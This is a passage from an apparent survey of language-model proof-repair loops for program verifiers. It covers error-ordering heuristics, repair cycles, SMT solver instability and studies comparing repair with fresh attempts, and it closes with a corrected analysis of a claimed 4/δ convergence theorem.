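A verifier often reports several errors at once. A plain refinement loop passes them all to the model, but VeruSAGE and an older pipeline, AutoVerus, choose one kind of error per round from a fixed priority list. Type mismatches come first, followed by preconditions about vector length, possible overflows, and loop invariants that fail before the loop starts. VeruSAGE's list also includes invariants that fail at the end of the loop body. If none of these errors is present, the pipelines repair the first error in Verus's output.

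Part of this order is justified because Verus does not attempt any proofs until the types are right. Similarly, the repair loop in *CIR+CVN* (2026), a system for concurrent programs, removes deadlocks before it checks whether the program can reach its goals, since a deadlock may be the reason that it cannot. But the list also imposes an order on failed proof obligations in Verus, which have no such order.

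Jiang and colleagues show how this can stall a run. Their successful repair of the 64-bit sum program, described earlier, departed from the priority list. The default run followed the list, which ranks the possible overflow above the failing invariant, so it repaired the overflow first. This left a failed assertion as the only kind of error, and the pipeline worked on it for the remaining four rounds. Verus reported 5 proved obligations and 1 error both at the start and after all five rounds.

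The invariant was the better target because proving it also helps with the overflow error. It connects the running total to the mathematical sum 1 + 2 + … + n, so once Verus verifies it, an upper bound on that sum also limits the running total and rules out overflow.

No fixed ranking of error types could have reproduced the successful run, even with invariants moved to the top of the list. After the first repair, the run reached three states in a row that reported the same two kinds of error, a failed assertion and a possible overflow. It repaired the assertion in the first two and the overflow in the third, and at each state the other choice led to no proof within the five rounds. Always picking the repair with the best immediate result would also have failed. At the first of these states, repairing the overflow gave 6 proved obligations and repairing the assertion gave 5, but only repairing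 the assertion led to a proof.

To find out how common this is, Jiang and colleagues built 3,224 repair trees from 684 tasks. Each tree starts from one faulty program. Whenever Verus reports several kinds of error, the tree branches and records what happens after repairing each one, for up to five rounds. In 2,506 trees, the default run never had a choice, because each state had only one kind of error. In 230 of the other 718 trees (32.0 percent), some alternative did better than the default:

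| What the best alternative achieved | Trees |
|---|---|
| A proof where the default run failed | 39 |
| A proof in fewer rounds | 28 |
| More progress, though no run reached a proof | 163 |

The order of repair therefore decided between success and failure in 39 trees, or 1.2 percent of the total.

The researchers also tested how well any fixed rule could choose which error to address. At 4,943 states, one choice led to a strictly better outcome than all others. A rule that picked the choice that was most often best for each combination of reported errors was right at only 62.0 percent of these states, and a fixed priority list can do no better. For example, when the errors were a failed assertion and a possible overflow, overflow was the better choice at 361 states and the assertion at 276.

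The paper's system, VeruSteer, replaces the list with a small neural network that reads the program, Verus's output and the earlier repairs. On 1,270 test trees, it raised the number of verified programs from 185 to 194, with 12 gains and 3 losses. Even a perfect selector would have verified only 200, because there were just 15 test trees where the default failed and a recorded alternative succeeded.

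In most of the failed trees, the order of repair was not the main obstacle, at least within five rounds. On the test trees that offered a choice, five rounds under the default rule added an average of about one proved obligation in AutoVerus and 0.7 in VeruSAGE. VeruSteer improved each average by less than 0.1. The tree method is limited because it samples each repair only once and takes all repairs from one model, DeepSeek-Chat. Stronger models might benefit more from a good order, or they might need it less. The low success rates also reflect this setup. *VeruSAGE*, the study that introduced the pipeline, reports that its best combination of model and agent completed over 80 percent of its system-verification tasks.

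Hand-written repair rules can also go out of date. Yang and colleagues found that AutoVerus did worse than the plain loop on VerusBench with all five models. With DeepSeek-V3.1, AutoVerus proved 24.7 percent of the tasks and the plain loop proved 60.3 percent. They attribute this partly to AutoVerus being built for an older version of Verus.

### Repairs that undo each other

Repairs can interfere with each other because a verifier must prove an invariant as well as use it. A stronger invariant makes the code after the loop easier to verify, but is harder to prove. Similarly, a new precondition makes a method easier to prove, but every caller must then satisfy it.

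The sum example came close to a cycle for this reason. The limit `0 <= i <= n` removed one error and caused another, and the model then corrected the limit. If the model had deleted it instead, the program would have been the same as in round two, with the same postcondition error, and the model might well have added the same limit again. A model that always gives the same answer to the same input, and sees only the latest program and its errors, will repeat itself forever once it returns to an earlier program. Real models usually choose their output partly at random, so they can escape the cycle, though not necessarily soon.

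AutoVerus and VeruSAGE reduce the risk by discarding any repair that fails their checks. This prevents rejected edits from accumulating, but a run can then stall instead of cycling, as in the streaks of rejected repairs on IronKV. Requiring every repair to reduce the number of errors would be too strict, because the successful repair of the 64-bit sum program started with one error and later passed through a state with two.

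An interrupted edit can also undo earlier work. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* describes agents that ran out of budget halfway through a change and left the file worse than before, unless the surrounding program restored it.

There is little published evidence that refinement runs return to an earlier program. The `only_once` run is the clearest logged example of a cycle, but it returned only to an earlier error, and interference between repairs was not the cause. Chang and colleagues say their analysis looks for oscillations, but their published summary counts only repeated rejections. Jiang and colleagues cite a case study of Verus specifications for the operating system Asterinas that reports regressions and stalled repairs. None of these sources gives the share of runs that return to an earlier program. Measuring that share would also require separating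 accidental returns from deliberate ones, such as those VeruSAGE sometimes makes to an earlier candidate.

### Unstable solvers

Sometimes an obligation fails although nothing relevant to it has changed. The main reason is how SMT solvers handle statements that begin with "for all". Such a statement has infinitely many instances, and the solver uses heuristics to choose which ones to try. The queries can also be very long. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Verus query of about 6,000 lines for a single, simple loop invariant, mostly because Verus includes general facts about vectors and other standard types. Reordering these facts or adding an irrelevant one can lead the solver to try different instances.

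Dafny users had this problem before language models wrote their proofs. Ho and Pit-Claudel (2024), in *Incremental Proof Development in Dafny with Module-Based Induction*, describe how small changes cause unpredictable variations in verification time. A proof may gradually become less stable until its verification time rises sharply, and by then the user has little information to diagnose the problem. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) cites earlier work that identified irrelevant context as one of the causes. A refinement loop can add such context because models tend to leave old assertions and lemmas in place when they try something new.

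Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, measured the effect on queries from ESBMC and other sources. They shuffled the order of the assertions in each query, which leaves its meaning unchanged, and timed the solvers on each version. They classed a query as unstable if the standard deviation of its solving times was at least as large as the mean or, when some versions timed out, if the solver neither reliably succeeded nor reliably failed.

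By this standard, Z3 was unstable on 8 percent of randomly chosen ESBMC queries, and cvc5, another widely used solver, on 6 percent. On hard queries, chosen because at least one of the solvers had timed out on them, the figures were 29 and 9 percent, so 29 percent is not typical of ordinary programs. Some queries took Z3 or cvc5 many minutes, up to nearly sixteen, in their original order and almost no time in another.

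The solver's time limit also affects how many provable obligations are reported as failures. Shah and colleagues tested several solvers on 4,086 Verus queries from projects already verified with Z3, so every query was known to be provable. When Z3 also had to write out its proofs, which slows it down, it solved 82.7 percent of the queries within 10 seconds and 97.7 percent within 60. With the 10-second limit, a pipeline using this configuration would treat about one in six provable obligations as failures. Without proof output, Z3 solved almost all the queries, but only because they were chosen from those it had already solved. The test therefore cannot show how often Z3 fails to prove true obligations in a model's unfinished drafts.

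In a refinement loop, an unstable solver can produce an error in a part of the program that the last edit did not touch. The model may then rewrite a correct proof, which changes the next query to the solver again. In a log, this would look like wandering. But these studies measured solvers separately from language models, so they do not show how many refinement runs fail for this reason. *TLAPS-Bench* suggests that timeouts are a minor cause of failure there. Only 21 of the 2,068 failed attempts ended with a timeout, although agents may have abandoned other proofs after timeouts, before submitting anything.

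### Tasks that no proof can complete

Some runs stall because the model is trying to prove something false. Suppose someone removes the precondition `n >= 0` from the sum function. For n = −5, the loop never runs and the function returns 0, but the postcondition requires 10. If the model may change only the annotations, no invariant can fix this. If it may also change the code, the task becomes possible again, because the function can simply return n(n + 1)/2. A contradictory postcondition is worse. No terminating program can return a result that is both greater and less than n, whatever the model is free to change. (Contradictory preconditions have the opposite effect and make every proof trivial.)

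Benchmarks can contain false statements, which cannot be proved. VERINA has one, and a system that looks only for proofs would fail on that task however many attempts it had.

A model can also set itself an impossible target. For example, it might split a true theorem into three lemmas, one of which is false, and use the rest of its budget trying to prove that lemma. Tan reports that a system that divides proofs into parts can keep using resources without reaching a solution if it divides the problem badly or misjudges its progress on one branch. The prover in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) handles such dead ends with a separate reviewer, which can return to an earlier step when the current goal turns out to be unprovable.

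When a language model does some of the checking, its requirements can be impossible to meet even if the theorem is true. Xie and Wang built a system in which one model translates Z3's proofs into readable Verus steps and others check that no essential step is missing. They found that a checker might treat a trivial fact such as 0 = 0 as a missing step and keep reporting the translation as incomplete, so the loop never ended. They had to add instructions to ignore such steps.

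Failed attempts alone don't show whether a task is false or is true but too hard for the model, because both can cause the same long stall. More rounds help only if the task is true. To show that it is false, a pipeline has to find a counterexample or prove the negation, and that search may also fail.

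## Is repairing a failed attempt better than starting afresh?

After a failed round, a pipeline can show the model its failed attempt, the verifier's error messages, or both, and prompt it to repair the attempt. It can also discard everything and prompt the model to start afresh. Most of the pipelines described so far use repair. Some researchers credit the verifier's feedback for their results, while others find that the same number of fresh attempts would have done about as well, or better.

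### Why the comparison needs equal budgets

The case for repair often rests on a comparison with direct generation, but a repair loop also gets more attempts, and these help even without feedback. *AxDafny* (2026), for example, describes a system that repairs Dafny programs using the verifier's errors. The system verified 56.4 percent of a set of competition-style problems, while GPT-5.5 verified 11.6 percent by writing programs directly.

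If each fresh attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.116 for every task, seven fresh attempts would solve 58 percent of the tasks, slightly more than the repair system did. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which makes the gain from repeated attempts smaller. In the extreme case, a model always solves 11.6 percent of the tasks and never solves the rest, so further attempts add nothing. The two AxDafny percentages alone are therefore not enough to determine how much of the improvement came from the feedback.

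*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repairing failed programs with writing the same number of programs afresh, using Python problems checked by tests. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs and repaired each failed one once, it solved 1.05 times as many problems as it did by starting afresh each time. When it wrote only two programs and made ten repairs of each, it solved 0.97 times as many. Writing more varied first drafts helped more than making more repairs, because one of the drafts was more likely to be close to a correct program.

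In these experiments the model had to explain what was wrong with its program before repairing it. When human programmers wrote the explanations for GPT-4 instead, the share of repairs that passed the tests rose from 33.3 to 52.6 percent. Olausson and colleagues therefore suspect that the main limit on repair is the model's ability to diagnose its own mistakes. A formal verifier could in principle help with diagnosis, but its error messages often don't identify the cause either.

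Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, shows how much the measured benefit of repair depends on the baseline. He tested small code models on 378 Python tasks, with up to eight retries per task. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 56.6 percent of the tasks in one attempt, 68.8 percent when it could repair its programs using the test output, and 74.9 percent when it made fresh attempts instead. Repair was therefore 12.2 percentage points better than a single attempt but 6.1 points worse than starting afresh. The model also solved 68.8 percent when it saw its failed program and was told only that it was wrong, so the details of the test output did not raise its success rate.

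Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, the tendency of a model to stay close to a failed attempt it can see. Between 33 and 68 percent of the repairs were nearly identical to the previous program, compared with 2 to 14 percent of the fresh attempts. Across six model configurations, the loss from showing the failed program was smaller for better models, at 13.8 points for the weakest and 1.9 for the strongest. Six configurations are too few to establish a general rule, and even the strongest was a 7-billion-parameter model, far weaker than the models that now solve verification benchmarks.

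The same split between weak and strong models appears in verified programming. *AlgoVeri* (2026), which introduced the benchmark of textbook algorithms, compares chains of up to 15 repair rounds with the same total number of fresh attempts. For open models, the chains did no better than fresh attempts and often did worse. Gemini-3 Flash, a stronger commercial model, kept improving over 15 rounds in both Dafny and Verus, and its Dafny pass rate nearly tripled. But this improvement does not show that 15 fresh attempts would have done worse.

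### Taking the repair prompt apart

A repair prompt usually contains an instruction to try again, a notice of failure, the failed attempt and the errors. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, varied these separately to see which help. They used difficult problems from MiniF2F, a collection of competition mathematics problems stated in Lean, so their results concern mathematical proofs, not software. Lean checks each proof against a fixed theorem statement, which the model cannot weaken.

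They tested two models without further training. Qwen3.6-27B is a general-purpose model, run with its thinking mode off, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B specialises in Lean proofs. For each model and problem, they chose one of the model's failed proofs and asked the model for four new proofs under each version of the prompt. Because every version started from the same failure, differences in the results come from the prompt and from chance.

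In some versions, Li and Li replaced the error message with one from another problem, chosen either at random or to match the real one in type and length, to test whether the message's content matters. To test whether any failed proof does harm, they replaced the model's own with a failed proof of another theorem. The table gives the number of problems that each model solved at least once in four tries.

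| Prompt, in addition to the theorem | Qwen (of 167) | DeepSeek-Prover (of 137) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 29 |
| Instruction to produce a correct, complete proof | 45 | 34 |
| Instruction and failure notice | 33 | 35 |
| Instruction, notice and error | 41 | 30 |
| Instruction, notice and failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Instruction, notice, failed proof and its error | 40 | 12 |
| Instruction, notice, failed proof and a random wrong error | 26 | 16 |
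| Instruction, notice, failed proof and a matched wrong error | 27 | 12 |
| Instruction, notice and another theorem's failed proof | 42 | 33 |

The main comparison is between a fresh attempt with the instruction and a full repair prompt with the failed proof and its error. With Qwen, fresh attempts solved 45 problems and repair solved 40. Repair was 3.0 percentage points behind, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 8.4 points behind to 2.4 ahead, so the experiment doesn't settle which method is better for Qwen. With DeepSeek-Prover, fresh attempts solved 34 problems and repair solved 12. Repair was clearly worse for this model, at 16.1 points behind with an interval from 22.6 to 10.2 behind.

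Most of the harm came from the failed proof. Adding it to the instruction and notice cut the number of solved problems from 33 to 18 for Qwen and from 35 to 14 for DeepSeek-Prover. The intervals for both drops exclude zero, although Qwen's narrowly misses significance after a correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.055). The longer prompt cannot explain the drops, since adding a failed proof of a different theorem made no detectable difference.

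The correct error message helped Qwen when the model could also see the failed proof. It raised the count from 18 to 40, a gain of 13.2 points (interval 7.2 to 19.2), while wrong messages raised it only to 26 or 27. So the content of the message mattered, not just the presence of feedback. DeepSeek-Prover showed no such gain. Without the failed proof, neither model did detectably better with the correct message than with a wrong one. This is not very surprising, since a message about line 7 of a proof is hard to use without the proof.

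When shown its own failed proof, Qwen returned an exact copy in 16.6 percent of its samples and DeepSeek-Prover did so in 60.8 percent. When shown a failed proof of a different theorem instead, they repeated their earlier proof of the current theorem in only 0.6 and 1.6 percent of samples, respectively. Lean had already rejected the copied proofs, so every copy wasted an attempt.

Li and Li do not claim that copying caused the whole loss, and their counts suggest that exact copies explain only part of it. Without the failed proof, 81 of Qwen's 668 samples passed. If copies had displaced 16.6 percent of these samples at random, about 68 would still have passed, but with it only 36 did. Many of the other samples were probably close variants of the failed proof, or used the same unsuccessful approach.

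Thirty problems in both sets are impossible for any model, because the current Lean library no longer accepts the notation in their statements. The conclusions stay the same without them.

### Sixty-four attempts in a row

Testing a single repair may not be enough, since the runs described earlier sometimes needed several rounds. Li and Li therefore chose 11 problems for each model and allowed up to 64 attempts per run, with ten runs per problem for each kind of history. The prompt kept only the most recent failures that fit within a length limit. Once that limit was reached, a typical prompt with failed proofs and errors included the last 7 attempts for Qwen and the last 18 for DeepSeek-Prover.

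| What the model saw of earlier attempts | Qwen, solved within 64 | DeepSeek-Prover, solved within 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh attempts) | 62.8% | 75.3% |
| Errors only | 63.6% | 67.3% |
| Failed proofs and errors | 44.5% | 24.5% |
| Failed proofs only | 22.7% | 24.5% |

For DeepSeek-Prover, fresh attempts beat full repair by 50.7 points, with an interval from 34.5 to 66.4. For Qwen, fresh attempts led by 18.3 points, but the interval runs from 41.8 in favour of fresh attempts to 5.3 in favour of repair. With only 11 problems, even a difference this large can be due to the choice of problems. The difference remained at least 12.1 points when any one problem was left out, so no single problem determined its direction.

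Correct error messages again helped Qwen repair proofs. Adding them to a history of failed proofs raised its score by 21.8 points (interval 10.9 to 32.7), while adding matched but wrong messages had no benefit. Showing Qwen the error messages without the failed proofs worked about as well as starting afresh. On these problems, feedback partly made up for the harm of showing old proofs, but leaving the proofs out would have avoided that harm.

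The runs also show how often attempts were repeated, which the logs in the previous section did not. When Qwen could see failed proofs and errors, 65.7 percent of its attempts exactly repeated an earlier proof, compared with none when it could see only errors. These figures count attempts, so long unsuccessful runs weigh more heavily, and they include immediate repeats as well as true cycles.

Comparing equal numbers of attempts still favours repair, because it ignores how much longer repair prompts are. With Qwen, a repair attempt used about 9,100 input tokens on average and a fresh attempt used 115. When Li and Li allowed each run 200,000 tokens of input and output combined, repair fell 25.9 points behind fresh attempts for Qwen and 73.5 points behind for DeepSeek-Prover. The interval for the Qwen difference just excludes zero, but an exact test, which is more reliable for 11 problems,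 gives p = 0.066.

Counting only the tokens that the model writes favours repair most. By that count, repair and fresh attempts were level for Qwen at 20,000 tokens, while DeepSeek-Prover's repairs were still 28.2 points behind its fresh attempts at 5,000. Providers usually charge less for input than for output, so the difference in actual cost would probably fall between the results of counting output alone and counting input and output equally.

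Li and Li chose problems that the models rarely solved, and showed them failures without any selection or summary. They cite a study by Requena and colleagues in which an agent with frontier models, library search and a managed history did better by refining its proofs than by making repeated single attempts. Both results may be right, since an agent that can look up a missing lemma can use an error that may not help a model without tools.

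### FORGE, where repair succeeded every time

The strongest result for repair comes from FORGE, a pipeline that verifies Java code for robot controllers without requiring the developer to write or read formal models (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 4.8, working as a coding agent, writes the controller from a list of requirements. FORGE then extracts a state machine, which describes the controller's modes and the events that switch it between them, and generates input for three verifiers.

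Dafny checks preconditions and postconditions on each transition. FDR4, a model checker for communicating processes, checks for deadlocks and endless internal activity. Isabelle proves that the state machine preserves its invariants and always has a possible next step. The extraction works only on code with a regular structure, so the prompts forbid some ordinary Java features, such as lambdas and streams. Other checks detect compilation errors, forbidden constructs, requirements without code and trivial proof obligations.

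When a check fails, FORGE traces the problem back to the Java source and suggests a fix. In one case, a controller had an empty terminal mode called `Final`. Dafny and FDR4 accepted the controller, but Isabelle could not complete its proof because no operation covered that mode. FORGE suggested adding an idle transition that keeps the controller in `Final`. The model added it without having to interpret the failed Isabelle proof, and the proof then went through.

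Wei and colleagues tested three controllers: one for a small ground robot, one that keeps an underwater vehicle safe, and one for a robot that searches for chemical leaks. They range from 221 to 618 lines of Java and from 23 to 81 requirements. For each controller, the model made ten independent first drafts without any feedback. None of the 30 passed every check:

- All ten ground-robot drafts compiled, but Dafny and Isabelle rejected every one. Each contained the same name clash between the robot's clock and a reserved word.
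- Nine of the underwater-vehicle drafts compiled, and Dafny rejected every draft that reached it.
- None of the chemical-detector drafts compiled.

With feedback, all 15 runs (five per controller) succeeded, 12 in two rounds and 3 in three rounds. No round reintroduced a failure that an earlier round had fixed, so these runs show none of the interference between repairs described in the previous section. Larger controllers did not need noticeably more rounds.

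Wei and colleagues ran the loop 15 more times with the verifiers' results hidden, to separate the verifiers' contribution from the other feedback. The language model still received errors from compilation and model extraction. Every run ended with a controller that failed at least one verifier, but each run stopped as soon as the visible checks passed, after one or two rounds. The test therefore shows that code can pass the other checks and still fail verification, but not what more attempts without verifier feedback would have achieved.

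The 30 first drafts are better evidence on that point, although Wei and colleagues present them as a test of single attempts. They amount to ten fresh attempts per controller, all of which failed, while repair never took more than three rounds. The first drafts in the 15 successful runs also failed, but one failed only a check on the form of the source code, so repairing it did not require the verifiers' feedback.

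This is a much better result for repair than Li and Li's, but it comes from three controllers, one model and five runs per controller. A FORGE round also involves much more work than one of Qwen's repair attempts. In the runs where Wei and colleagues recorded token use, the model wrote roughly 250,000 to 500,000 tokens over two or three rounds, while Qwen wrote about 1,600 per attempt.

### Do systematic errors explain the difference?

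These results may differ because of whether fresh attempts repeat the same error. If they all do, trying again is useless, but an error message can be decisive. If the errors vary, a later draft may avoid them by chance, and showing the model its old draft only encourages it to keep its mistakes.

The name clash in FORGE fits this explanation well. All ten fresh drafts contained it, presumably because the name was legal in Java and caused a problem only after translation. The model could not have learned from Java's rules that it needed a different name, but it could have learned this from a single correction.

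Li and Li's Qwen results seem to offer a second example. In 50 of the 167 problems, the failed proof used Lean 3 syntax, which Lean 4 rejects. Most of the benefit of correct errors came from these problems. Qwen solved 8 of the 50 when only the failed proof was added to the instruction and notice, and 25 when the error was added too. On the other 117 problems, adding the error raised the count only from 10 to 15, and the interval for that increase includes zero.

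But fresh attempts solved 31 of the same 50 problems, six more than repair with the correct error. The interval for this difference runs from 26 points in favour of fresh attempts to zero, so the result doesn't support repair even where the explanation predicts an advantage.

The reason is that Qwen's fresh attempts did not always repeat the mistake. When the prompt contained just the instruction and failure notice, 32.5 percent of its samples on these problems used `begin`, a Lean 3 keyword. When the prompt also included the failed proof, the share rose to 73.5 percent. Showing the old proof made an occasional error frequent, and adding the error message mostly undid that damage. A single failed attempt therefore cannot show whether an error is systematic, and a pipeline would need several fresh drafts to find out.

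DeepSeek-Prover made an error that was closer to systematic, but Lean's error messages did not help correct it. The model often used lemma names from the 2024 version of Lean's mathematics library that the maintainers have since changed. These outdated names made up 93 percent of the unknown names in its failed samples. Lean's error message reports that a name is unknown, which is little use to a model that hasn't learned the new one. On the 18 problems where the failed proof had such a name, adding the correct error message to that proof brought no gain. Access to the current library might have made the same message useful.

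So repeated errors alone do not make feedback useful. The model must also be able to find the fix, whether from the message, its own knowledge or a tool. FORGE's corrections often state the fix directly.

A study of loop invariants provides more evidence that the content of the message matters. Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (2025), in *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, gave GPT-4o and Mistral-large two incorrect invariants for each of 210 problems and asked for repairs. When the message named the condition that had failed, GPT-4o repaired 6 percent of the 420 invariants and Mistral-large 4 percent. When the message also gave variable values for which the condition failed, the rates rose to 16 and 7 percent. Some of the successful repairs only removed a stray word, such as `code`, that had broken the syntax.

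Concrete values can also mislead the model into fixing one case at a time. In an example that Akhond and colleagues examined, an invariant failed for n = −1. The model changed it to handle that value, and the new version failed for n = −2. After more such changes, the model returned to its original invariant and began the same sequence again. This is a true cycle as defined in the previous section, because the model returned to the same program and not just the same error. The model needed a general relation between the variables, but each counterexample ruled out only one wrong answer.

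These repair rates are low, but they do not show that fresh attempts would have been better, because Akhond and colleagues did not compare repair with fresh attempts. In a separate experiment, using a prompt with general instructions, GPT-4o found a correct invariant for 27 percent of the problems within ten fresh attempts. Its average success rate per attempt could be anywhere from about 3 to 27 percent, depending on how difficulty varies between problems. GPT-4o's repair rates of 6 and 16 percent both fall within that range.

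### Long programs, strong models and better prompts

Task length may explain more of the difference than the type of error. Suppose a program has 20 independent parts and the model gets each part right with probability 0.9. A fresh draft is fully correct only 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰), and three fresh drafts give a 32 percent chance that at least one is correct. If the model instead keeps the correct parts and rewrites only the wrong ones, with the same 0.9 probability of getting each right, then after a first draft and two rounds of repair all 20 parts are correct with probability 0.999²⁰, or 98 percent.

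With a single part, both methods have the same chance of success, because repair's advantage in this example comes from keeping work that is already correct. FORGE's controllers are long enough for this to matter, and no run failed a check it had already passed. A competition proof may depend on one idea, so a failed one may contain little worth keeping. Real parts also interact, so the calculation overstates the advantage whenever one repair breaks another part or the model copies the mistake.

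The studies also differ in the strength of the models they used. The clearest losses from repair come from models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, while FORGE used a frontier model working as an agent. Verma's results suggest that anchoring does less harm as models improve, but he did not test frontier models. Qwen's results show that the harm can still be large for a model with 27 billion parameters when it sees only raw failures.

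The prompt for fresh attempts matters too. Adding the sentence "Produce a correct, complete proof" tripled the number of problems that Qwen solved, from 15 to 45. Repair would have shown a large advantage over fresh attempts with the bare prompt, but none over fresh attempts with the better one. In FORGE, the prompt for fresh drafts did not warn the model about the name clash. After the first run revealed the clash, adding a warning to that prompt might have prevented it in every later draft, without showing the model any failed code. Wei and colleagues did not test this, so their results do not show how much of the benefit came from the correction and how much from keeping the draft.

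The benchmark results described earlier also don't show whether repair works better than starting afresh. On VERINA, systems that used Lean's feedback did far better than models without it, but some of those systems also ran newer models. In the ten-round Verus test on VeriContest, most of Claude Opus 5.5's successes came after the first round. The test didn't include nine fresh attempts at each problem still unsolved after that round, which would have shown how many of the later successes depended on the verifier's error messages.

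## What does the 4/δ convergence theorem prove?

The results so far describe past runs, so they don't show whether the next run will finish or how many rounds it will need. Dantas and colleagues address both questions with a theorem in *The 4/δ Bound*, published in November 2025 and later revised. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a run reaches a verified program with probability 1 and takes 4/δ rounds on average, where δ is the chance that one round completes the current stage of the work.

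They want a theorem because existing pipelines have three problems. First, a run may alternate between syntax errors and logical failures and never finish, which they consider unacceptable for software such as flight control. Second, resource use is unbounded, since nobody can set a reliable timeout without knowing how many rounds to expect. Third, engineers have no systematic way to predict verification time from a model's ability, especially if that ability changes during a run.

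### A chain of four stages

The theorem is about an absorbing Markov chain, a simple random process that stands in for the language model and the verifier. A Markov chain moves between states at random, and the chances of its next move depend only on its present state. An absorbing state is one that the chain never leaves.

The chain has five states. Four are stages of work, and the fifth is absorbing:

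1. CodeGen, in which the model writes the code.
2. Compilation, in which the code has to compile.
3. InvariantSynth, in which the model supplies loop invariants.
4. SMTSolving, in which the solver has to prove the obligations.
5. Verified.

In each round, the run either completes its current stage, with probability δ, and moves to the next one, or retries the same stage. For example, a run might write acceptable code in round 1, fail to compile in round 2, compile in round 3, fail to find an invariant in rounds 4 and 5, find one in round 6 and complete the proof in round 7.

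In the theorem's mathematical model, δ is the same for all four stages and doesn't change, however many rounds have failed. A run also never returns to an earlier stage, so a failed proof cannot send the language model back to rewrite its code. The theorem can follow from these assumptions whether or not real refinement loops satisfy them.

### From one stage to 4/δ

The first result is that the run finishes with probability 1. From the first stage, it finishes within the next four rounds if all four succeed, which has probability δ⁴. The chance is higher from later stages, so the run always has at least a δ⁴ chance of finishing in the next four rounds. The chance that it is still unfinished after m blocks of four rounds is therefore at most (1 − δ⁴)ᵐ, which shrinks towards zero as m grows if δ is greater than zero.

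The theorem does not give a round by which every run must finish. Unless δ is 1, a run can fail any number of times in a row, although long streaks are very unlikely.

The argument also requires δ to be greater than zero. If the postcondition is contradictory, for example, the last stage cannot succeed and the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem is compatible with the undecidability of verification because it assumes that the pipeline can complete every stage, and nobody has a general method for checking that in advance.

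The second result is the average number of rounds. Let m now stand for the average number of rounds that a run spends in one stage. It always spends one round there, and with probability 1 − δ it is then back where it started. Therefore m = 1 + (1 − δ)m, which gives m = 1/δ. The average for four stages is the sum of their averages:

1/δ + 1/δ + 1/δ + 1/δ = 4/δ.

The same reasoning gives the spread around this average. Let M be the number of rounds in one stage and s the average of M². Then s = 1 + (1 − δ)(2/δ + s), so s = (2 − δ)/δ². Subtracting the square of M's average, 1/δ², leaves a variance of (1 − δ)/δ² for one stage. The stages are independent, so their variances add up to 4(1 − δ)/δ² for the whole run. At δ = 0.5, the average is 8 rounds and the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is about 2.8.

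All of this is standard probability theory. M follows a geometric distribution, which describes the wait for a first success, and the total follows a negative binomial distribution, which here describes the wait for the fourth success. The paper's new claim is that verification pipelines behave this way.

The paper's background section also gives a different formula for the average, (4 − 3δ)/δ, or 4/δ − 3, and calls it exact too. The two formulas cannot both be right for the same chain, since at δ = 0.5 the second gives 5 rounds instead of 8. The second would be correct if one round could pass through several stages and stopped only at the first failure. A run would then need one round for each failure plus a final round in which everything passes, for an average of 4(1 − δ)/δ + 1 = 4/δ − 3. This formula may be left over from an earlier version of the model. It may also explain why the paper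 often says the average is "at most" 4/δ, although its theorem proves that the average is exactly 4/δ.

### An average, not a ceiling

A run can take more than 4/δ rounds, so 4/δ is not a "worst-case ceiling" for planning resources or a "hard limit" on computational cost, as Dantas and colleagues call it. At δ = 0.5, 4/δ is 8 rounds, and a run takes longer than that whenever its first 8 rounds include fewer than four successes. This happens in 93 of the 256 equally likely patterns of success and failure (1 with no successes, 8 with one, 28 with two and 56 with three), or 36 percent of runs. An engineer who stopped every run after 8 rounds would lose these runs, although all of them would eventually have succeeded.

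The paper's summary of findings correctly describes 4/δ as a predicted mean, not a safety margin. A timeout for a single run needs a different calculation, but the mean is useful for estimating the total rounds that many runs will need. A thousand independent runs at δ = 0.5 would need about 8,000 rounds in total, and almost always between 7,700 and 8,300.

### The tail bound and its correction

To set a timeout, an engineer needs to know the chance that a run is still unfinished after k rounds. The third part of the theorem gives an incorrect upper limit on this chance, α(1 − δ)ᵏ, where α is a constant that doesn't depend on k.

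The mistake is in the proof's description of Q, the matrix of chances of moving between the four unfinished stages in one round. Each row is a present stage and each column a next stage:

```
1−δ    δ     0     0
 0    1−δ    δ     0
 0     0    1−δ    δ
 0     0     0    1−δ
```

The entries of Q just above the main diagonal are δ, the chance of advancing to the next stage. The paper states that Q is diagonal, but that would make these entries zero, and no run could get from code generation to compilation.

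The correct chance is simple to work out. Every round succeeds with probability δ, whatever the stage, so a run is unfinished after k rounds exactly when at most three of those rounds have succeeded. If τ is the number of rounds that the run takes, then

P(τ > k) = (1 − δ)ᵏ + kδ(1 − δ)ᵏ⁻¹ + [k(k − 1)/2]δ²(1 − δ)ᵏ⁻² + [k(k − 1)(k − 2)/6]δ³(1 − δ)ᵏ⁻³.

The four terms are the chances of zero, one, two and three successes. The last includes the number of ways to place three successes among k rounds, which grows like k³. Dividing the sum by (1 − δ)ᵏ gives the smallest α that would work for a given k. At δ = 0.5, this is 15 for k = 4, 176 for k = 10 and 834 for k = 17. The required value keeps growing, so no constant works for every k.

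The paper sets α to the norm, a measure of size, of the matrix (I − Q)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. The entries of this inverse are the average numbers of rounds a run spends in each stage. The paper doesn't specify which norm, but a common choice is the largest row sum, which is 4/δ. At δ = 0.5, α is then 8, and the printed limit falls below 1 percent at 10 rounds (8/1,024, or about 0.8 percent). But 176/1,024, or about 17 percent, of runs are still unfinished at that point. The correct timeout for a 1 percent risk is 17 rounds.

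The same calculation for other values of δ gives:

| δ | Average rounds, 4/δ | Runs that take longer than the average | 1% timeout from the printed bound | Runs unfinished at that timeout | Correct 1% timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 42% | 79 rounds | 4% | 97 rounds |
| 0.3 | 13.3 | 42% | 21 rounds | 9% | 30 rounds |
| 0.5 | 8 | 36% | 10 rounds | 17% | 17 rounds |
| 0.8 | 5 | 26% | 4 rounds | 59% | 9 rounds |
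| 0.9 | 4.4 | 34% | 3 rounds | 100% | 7 rounds |

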